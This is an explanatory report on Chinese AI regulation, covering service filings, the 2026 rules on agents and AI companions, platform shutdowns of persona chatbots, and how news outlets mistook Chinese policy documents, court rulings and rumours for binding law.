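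The final measures were stricter in a few ways, adding the duty to report illegal content to the authorities and the article on foreign services. The CAC issued the draft alone, but two of the bodies that joined it for the final version, the planning commission and the science ministry, are responsible for promoting industry and research. That may explain some of the softening, but the published texts contain no reasons for the changes.

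### Filings and enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local offices, for products that use a model someone else has already filed. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so registrations more than doubled in ten months.

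These figures are good evidence that companies treat the measures as binding. No development plan has produced comparable figures. But the announcement does not include how many applicants the CAC rejected or how many services operate without filing. The announcement also requires applications already on the market to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The 2023 measures do not explicitly state that duty, although the algorithm provisions require companies to display their own filing numbers.

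Punishments are less well documented than filings. A newsletter by the law firm Merits & Tree lists two actions in February 2026. Internet regulators acted against false information that circulated without AI labels, and the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition in the AI industry. The competition cases show that regulators can also act against AI companies under laws that aren't specific to AI.

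The duty to label widened in September 2025, when separate measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect. They require visible labels on many kinds of content and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The CAC and three other agencies issued the measures under a notice, not an order, so in form they are a regulatory document.

### Agents and companions in 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry released implementation opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the document in full. Of its 38 numbered items, 19 describe uses the government would like to see, from pest diagnosis on farms to help with court files. Most of the verbs are "develop", "explore" and "encourage".

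The section on safety is more specific. It separates decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself, and it gives the user the final say. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to impose filing, testing and product recalls in accordance with the law. A hospital or bank could reasonably expect such rules and start preparing, but the opinions themselves set no filing procedure, compliance date or penalty.

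The interim measures on human-like AI services have all three. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools unless those do the same.

The two documents overlap on emotional dependence. The agent opinions want officials to guard against it, especially among children and the elderly. The interim measures turn the concern into instructions for companies, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out article by article:

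- Nobody may offer a virtual partner or relative to a minor, and a child under 14 needs a guardian's consent for other human-like services.
- The provider must remind a user of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- The provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial regulator when it launches the service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
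- Where no other law supplies a penalty, regulators may impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to make corrections or for serious cases, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers.

The fines that the CAC dropped from the generative AI draft in 2023 came back in 2026 for a narrower group of services. The binding measures again came out before the opinions, this time by four weeks.

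### What ByteDance and Alibaba did

According to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, ByteDance and Alibaba warned their users of agent shutdowns on 3 and 4 July. Alibaba's Qwen was to switch off human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its remaining agent functions on 15 July, the day the interim measures took effect. ByteDance's Doubao set its shutdown for 15 July, so reports that both companies disabled custom agents before the measures took effect are only partly accurate. Tencent had moved earlier, on 30 June, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

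"Agents" is a misleading word for what the companies removed. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that these were characters users had built for role-play, language practice or companionship, not software that books tickets or does the shopping. A reader who had just heard about the May opinions on agents could easily have linked the shutdowns to those opinions by mistake.

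The measures probably caused the shutdowns, but the companies' stated reasons varied. ByteDance's notice cited "product function adjustments". Lv (2026) reported in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, for which regulators had not yet issued detailed standards. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the companies also wanted to spend less on products that earned little.

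The companies went further than the measures required, at least in their main apps. The measures do not forbid adults from having AI companions, and ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app it also owns. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so ByteDance cannot have worried much about a fine of 100,000 yuan, but an order to stop the service would have hurt it far more. Article 25 also requires app stores to check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment, and lets them remove the app if it has not.

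### Does the distinction matter in a one-party state?

Sheehan argues that China's AI rules change how companies build and release their products, and the filings and the July shutdowns support him. By his account, some foreign commentators consider the rules unimportant because the Party can disregard them whenever it likes. He accepts that this objection has some basis in reality. The filings and shutdowns do not fully answer it, because Chinese regulators can also get results without a published rule.

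The clearest example is from February 2023, when Nikkei Asia, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms, directly or through third parties. It also reported that technology companies would have to report to regulators before launching similar services. The regulators published no text, and the 2023 measures did not yet exist even as a draft, but the instruction surely bound those companies more than most articles of Chinese law do.

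A campaign in late 2024 combined binding rules with policy guidance. In November, the four agencies behind the algorithm provisions sent local regulators a notice on "typical problems" with platforms' algorithms, with work to run until February 2025. Companies had to examine themselves first, and officials then checked the results. The provisions already covered several of the targets, including manipulated lists of trending topics, harsh schedules for delivery workers and price discrimination. But the notice, a policy document, also required platforms to offer more varied content, which Article 12 of the binding provisions only encourages.

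The binding rules even authorize this sort of pressure. Under Article 29 of the human-like services measures, regulators who see a significant risk may summon the head of a company for a talk, and the company must then make the changes they require.

Published rules still give companies advantages that a phone call does not, the most practical being time to prepare. Providers of AI companions had three months between the order and its effective date, and could read the user thresholds and maximum fines in advance. Tencent and Ant had no text to consult about ChatGPT, so they could not tell how far the ban extended or when it would lapse. The consultation on the 2023 draft also gave companies and scholars a specific text to criticise, and the requirement they had most reason to fear was not in the final rules.

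A written rule also limits officials, though less reliably. A regulator that fines a company under the algorithm provisions must base the penalty on a specific article and keep it within the range that article sets, and the company can challenge the decision. A company that receives an unpublished instruction has no formal decision to challenge. The protection is weakest where a rule is vaguely worded. The July measures, for example, depend on what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and Just Security found that they leave much of that judgement to providers.

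Finally, a published rule applies even to companies that no official has ever contacted. Regulators can call Tencent, but they could hardly call the developer of every small app on the registration list. The rule may still have less effect on those developers in practice. After the largest platforms closed their companion features in July 2026, smaller apps kept theirs running.

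## Which reports have mistaken policy for law, and what have analysts warned of?

News reports sometimes present Chinese AI policy as law, but the documented cases only weakly support the claim that Western media do so often. In a widely shared error of 2026, reporters described a court judgment, not a policy document, as a national ban. When the State Council issued a policy document on the same subject six months later, English-language reports mostly described it accurately. Some of the misleading reports came from India and China. A few cases also cannot show how often the mistake occurs. Measuring that would require checking a sample of reports against the Chinese text.

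### The layoff ban that was a court judgment

On 28 April 2026 the Intermediate People's Court in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, published a set of "typical cases" on AI companies and workers' rights. One concerned a quality-assurance supervisor named Zhou. After Zhou's employer gave part of the work to AI, it offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract. A district court found the dismissal unlawful, and the intermediate court rejected the company's appeal.

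Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer may end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The court held that a company's own decision to adopt AI is not such a change. The company therefore owed Zhou compensation at twice the ordinary severance rate, a sum that several Chinese reports put at more than 260,000 yuan, according to Ubergizmo (2026).

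Hale wrote in TechRadar's *China says it is illegal for companies to fire humans* that "China has made it illegal for companies to fire workers" whom AI can replace. The full headline of The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* also called such dismissals illegal and added that no Western country had done the same. Both articles later mentioned the courts, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have assumed China had passed a new statute.

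Other outlets reported the ruling accurately. Swezey's (2026) Bloomberg report, *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, attributed the decision to a court in both its headline and its text. The corrections came from the gadget site Ubergizmo and the games magazine PC Gamer. PC Gamer's *No, China hasn't made it illegal to fire humans* explained that the court had applied existing employment law, and that companies may still replace workers with AI if they offer a reasonable alternative job or pay substantial compensation.

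Chinese sources also gave the rulings the strong reading. Chen and Qin called them a "significant precedent" in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*, written for Caixin Global. PC Gamer also describes a report in which the State Council's information office said the case established a legal principle. But Chinese courts, unlike those in Britain or America, do not have to follow each other's judgments. A typical case mainly shows how the court that published it is likely to rule. An employer in Hangzhou would be unwise to ignore this one. It is a weaker guide for employers in other provinces, although a technology worker in Beijing had won a similar case in 2025.

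The judgment bound only one company, but the duty behind it came from a statute that already applied to every employer in China, so this was not quite a case of mistaking policy for law.

### What the October opinions ask of employers

The State Council's General Office addressed its opinions on AI and employment (Guobanfa [2026] No. 29) to provincial governments and ministries. The opinions are dated 16 October 2026 and were published a week later. The full text, which ifeng reprinted, has 18 items, and most give officials tasks such as recognising new occupations, running training courses and tracking job losses.

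Item 6, on displacement, encourages (鼓励) companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", to give affected workers advance notice when introducing AI on a large scale, and to help those workers move to other jobs. It does not specify how long the notice or the buffer should be, which companies it covers, or what happens to a company that provides neither. A company that gave no notice would not break any rule in the opinions, but it could still lose in court under the Labour Contract Law, as Zhou's employer did.

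Item 7 could affect companies more. Officials are to assess the employment risk when they review AI projects in the field of market access that might cause heavy job losses. A company that needs approval for such a project could reasonably expect extra questions and perhaps delay. The opinions do not require officials to reject a project that does badly, and they leave the assessment of other projects to local circumstances. Item 13 has officials press companies to guarantee pay, rest and safety "according to law", so those duties come from existing labour law.

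The verb each report chose for the clause on advance notice is a useful test of the coverage. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* kept the original verb. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) used a slightly stronger one. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) used stronger wording in its headline than in its text.

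| Text | Wording on advance notice to workers |
|---|---|
| The opinions | "Encourage" (鼓励) |
| Yicai Global | Companies are "encouraged" |
| Zhang and Fan | "Urging companies" |
| EconoTimes, article | Companies "are asked" |
| EconoTimes, headline | China "Tells Firms" |
| AI-generated digest on the page of Zhang and Fan | "Requiring" |

Only the last of these is plainly wrong. Zhang and Fan wrote that the plan was "directing officials" and "urging companies", which closely matches the document's structure. The digest beside their article, which Caixin labels as AI-generated and "for reference only", merged the two and described both as compulsory.

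Earlier coverage of AI and jobs had also used careful terms. When the labour ministry announced in January that it would issue a text on the subject, Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* correctly called it a "policy document" in its title. The Next Web's headline on the Zhou case was misleading, but its *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights* accurately described the 70 and 90 per cent adoption rates in the "AI Plus" opinions as targets in a "State Council guideline".

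This is a decent record, but Yicai and Caixin are Chinese publications with Chinese-speaking staff. Their accuracy is weak evidence about Western newsrooms.

### A law that has been coming since 2023

A different mistake is to treat the national AI law as passed when officials have only announced a bill. In June 2023 the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee. A month later, Sheehan expected China to release such a law "in the years ahead" and thought it could matter as much as the European Union's AI Act.

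Before the government produced a text, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a "model law" in August 2023, and a group of legal academics followed with a "scholars' draft" in March 2024. Both have numbered articles and liability provisions, so their English translations look much like bills. But no state body issued either one, and companies don't have to obey them. They are good evidence of what Chinese experts were debating, and officials may borrow from them.

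The State Council listed the draft law again in 2024. In 2025 it dropped the named bill and promised more loosely to advance legislation for the healthy development of AI. The NPC's work plans for 2025 and 2026 also mention AI legislation. In May 2026 the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Zhang (2026) in *Surge in AI-related court cases*. By the time of that report, a growing number of disputes had increased calls for a general legal framework. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

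All of these describe officials' workload. Even after the State Council submits a bill, the Standing Committee normally considers it three times and publishes it for comment. After more than three years of announcements, the government has yet to publish an official draft. China has been preparing an AI law since 2023, but any report that it already has one would be wrong.

Specialists can run into the same difficulty with a single rule. Sheehan's paper is dated 10 July 2023, the day the final measures on generative AI came out, so it describes the April draft, which required "true and accurate" output. Sheehan clearly labels it as a draft, and according to a note added later, the final version is "significantly less restrictive". Anyone quoting the paper without the note would attribute to China a requirement that never took effect.

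### Social credit and the influencers' degrees

The most famous precedent, China's "social credit system", has little to do with AI. In June 2014 the State Council issued a planning outline for the system, to run until 2020. It tasked officials with building records of trustworthiness in government, commerce, society and the courts. It did not create a score for every citizen, but in 2017 Rachel Botsman wrote in the British edition of *Wired* that taking part in China's "Citizen Scores" would be mandatory by 2020. The following year the American vice-president, Mike Pence, spoke of an "Orwellian system" due by the same date. No national score had been introduced by then, and officials were still consulting on a draft social credit law in late 2022.

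Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale who founded the site China Law Translate, objected to this coverage early on. In his 2017 essay *China through a Glass, Darkly*, he argued that foreign reporters had merged the government's programme with Sesame Credit, an optional scoring service run by an affiliate of the technology group Alibaba. His warning was only indirectly about mistaking plans for law, but merging the two schemes helps to explain that mistake, because a private score looked compulsory once reporters had attached it to a state plan with a deadline.

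Some of what foreigners called social credit was already binding. People who defy a court judgment can be blacklisted from buying air and high-speed rail tickets. The Supreme People's Court wrote the rules for that blacklist in 2013, a year before the outline, so the harshest part of the system did not depend on the outline.

In late October 2025, social media posts and news outlets claimed that a new Chinese law required influencers to hold a degree before they discussed medicine, law, finance or education. Posts making the claim drew 670,100 likes on TikTok. Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, traced the story to its origin in *No new Chinese law on influencers; livestream regulations took effect in 2022*. It found that two Indian outlets, CNBC TV18 and *The Economic Times*, and the British *Daily Mail* had repeated the claim, and that none of their reports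 identified the rule.

The source was most likely Article 13 of a code of conduct for online presenters, which the broadcasting regulator and the culture ministry issued in June 2022. The viral version differed from it in almost every particular:

| | Viral claim | 2022 code |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CAC | Broadcasting regulator and culture ministry |
| Date | In force from 25 October 2025 | Issued on 8 June 2022 |
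| Who must comply | All influencers | Livestreamers and other online presenters |
| Proof | In many versions, a university degree | "Relevant professional qualifications" |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No fines specified; broadcasting bans and blacklists in practice |

The fine may have come from a Cybersecurity Law amendment that lawmakers approved on 28 October, but Annie Lab found no evident link between that law and the code.

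Still, telling a livestreamer that the rule was fake would be a poor correction, because influencers who believed the story were mostly right about the restrictions they faced. The regulator said in 2022 that serious or repeated offenders would face broadcasting bans, and the CAC enforced the code in a 2024 campaign against false and vulgar livestreams. WeChat, one of the largest platforms, requires a livestreamer who registers as a doctor to work at a hospital in the top official grade, which is much harder to satisfy than a degree requirement. Earlier in October 2025, the state broadcaster had reported that Beijing's internet regulator was telling platforms to block accounts that impersonated doctors, lawyers and financial experts.

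### What Sheehan and DigiChina warned of

Sheehan's 2023 paper, often cited for the distinction between law and policy, draws it clearly. Its list of ten major AI documents describes the 2021 guiding opinions as "general guidance" and the provisions on recommendation algorithms as the "first major binding regulation on algorithms". The list does not criticize press coverage of these documents.

Sheehan explicitly warns of two other "traps". Some foreign commentators dismiss China's binding rules as meaningless, while others use them as a political prop. Sheehan's example of the second is Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, who called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" when announcing plans to regulate AI in 2023. Schumer argued that America should not let China "write the rules of the road". Sheehan thinks both habits distract people from what the rules require.

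Although the 2017 DigiChina brief talked of a wish list, it also warned mainly against taking Chinese documents too lightly. Carnegie researchers came closer to warning against mistaking policy for law when they wrote in 2025 that the AI safety framework was not binding, but they were describing one text and did not accuse anyone of misreading it. Citing these analysts for the view that Western media often mistake Chinese plans for law overstates what they claimed.

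### How the error arises

Translation causes some of the confusion. The October document is labelled "opinions" (意见), but translators choose other words because "opinions" suggests mere advice in English. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) uses "guidelines". Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) uses both "guidelines" and "policy measures". "Measures" can mislead because it is also the usual English title for binding rules, such as those on generative AI. Sheehan notes that translators render the stock phrases in Chinese titles in slightly different ways, so a reader may not realise that two reports concern the same document.

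Chinese policy documents often leave out the subject of a sentence, which can also mislead reporters. The line in item 6 on labour-intensive industries calls for a cautious approach to the scope, intensity and pace of AI adoption, without naming who should be cautious. Since the document addresses governments and ministries, the line most naturally refers to officials. EconoTimes instead wrote that companies "are asked to set limits". English usually requires a writer to name someone, and business reporters tend to think of businesses.

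Official English summaries sometimes omit important clauses. Xinhua's English report on the opinions lists the 18 tasks but leaves out the clause on advance notice, which was probably what foreign employers most wanted to read about. A reporter who doesn't read Chinese would have had to rely on another outlet for the clause's verb.

Headlines then remove any remaining precision. The short word "China" can stand for the State Council, a standards committee or a court in Hangzhou, and verbs such as "bans", "orders" and "tells" can replace the longer "encourages companies to explore". Reporters often do not write their own headlines, which may be why the articles on the Zhou case were better than their headlines.

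Copying does the most damage because it removes the chance to catch earlier mistakes. The outlets that repeated the influencer story would have seen from a link to the code of conduct that the "new law" was more than three years old.
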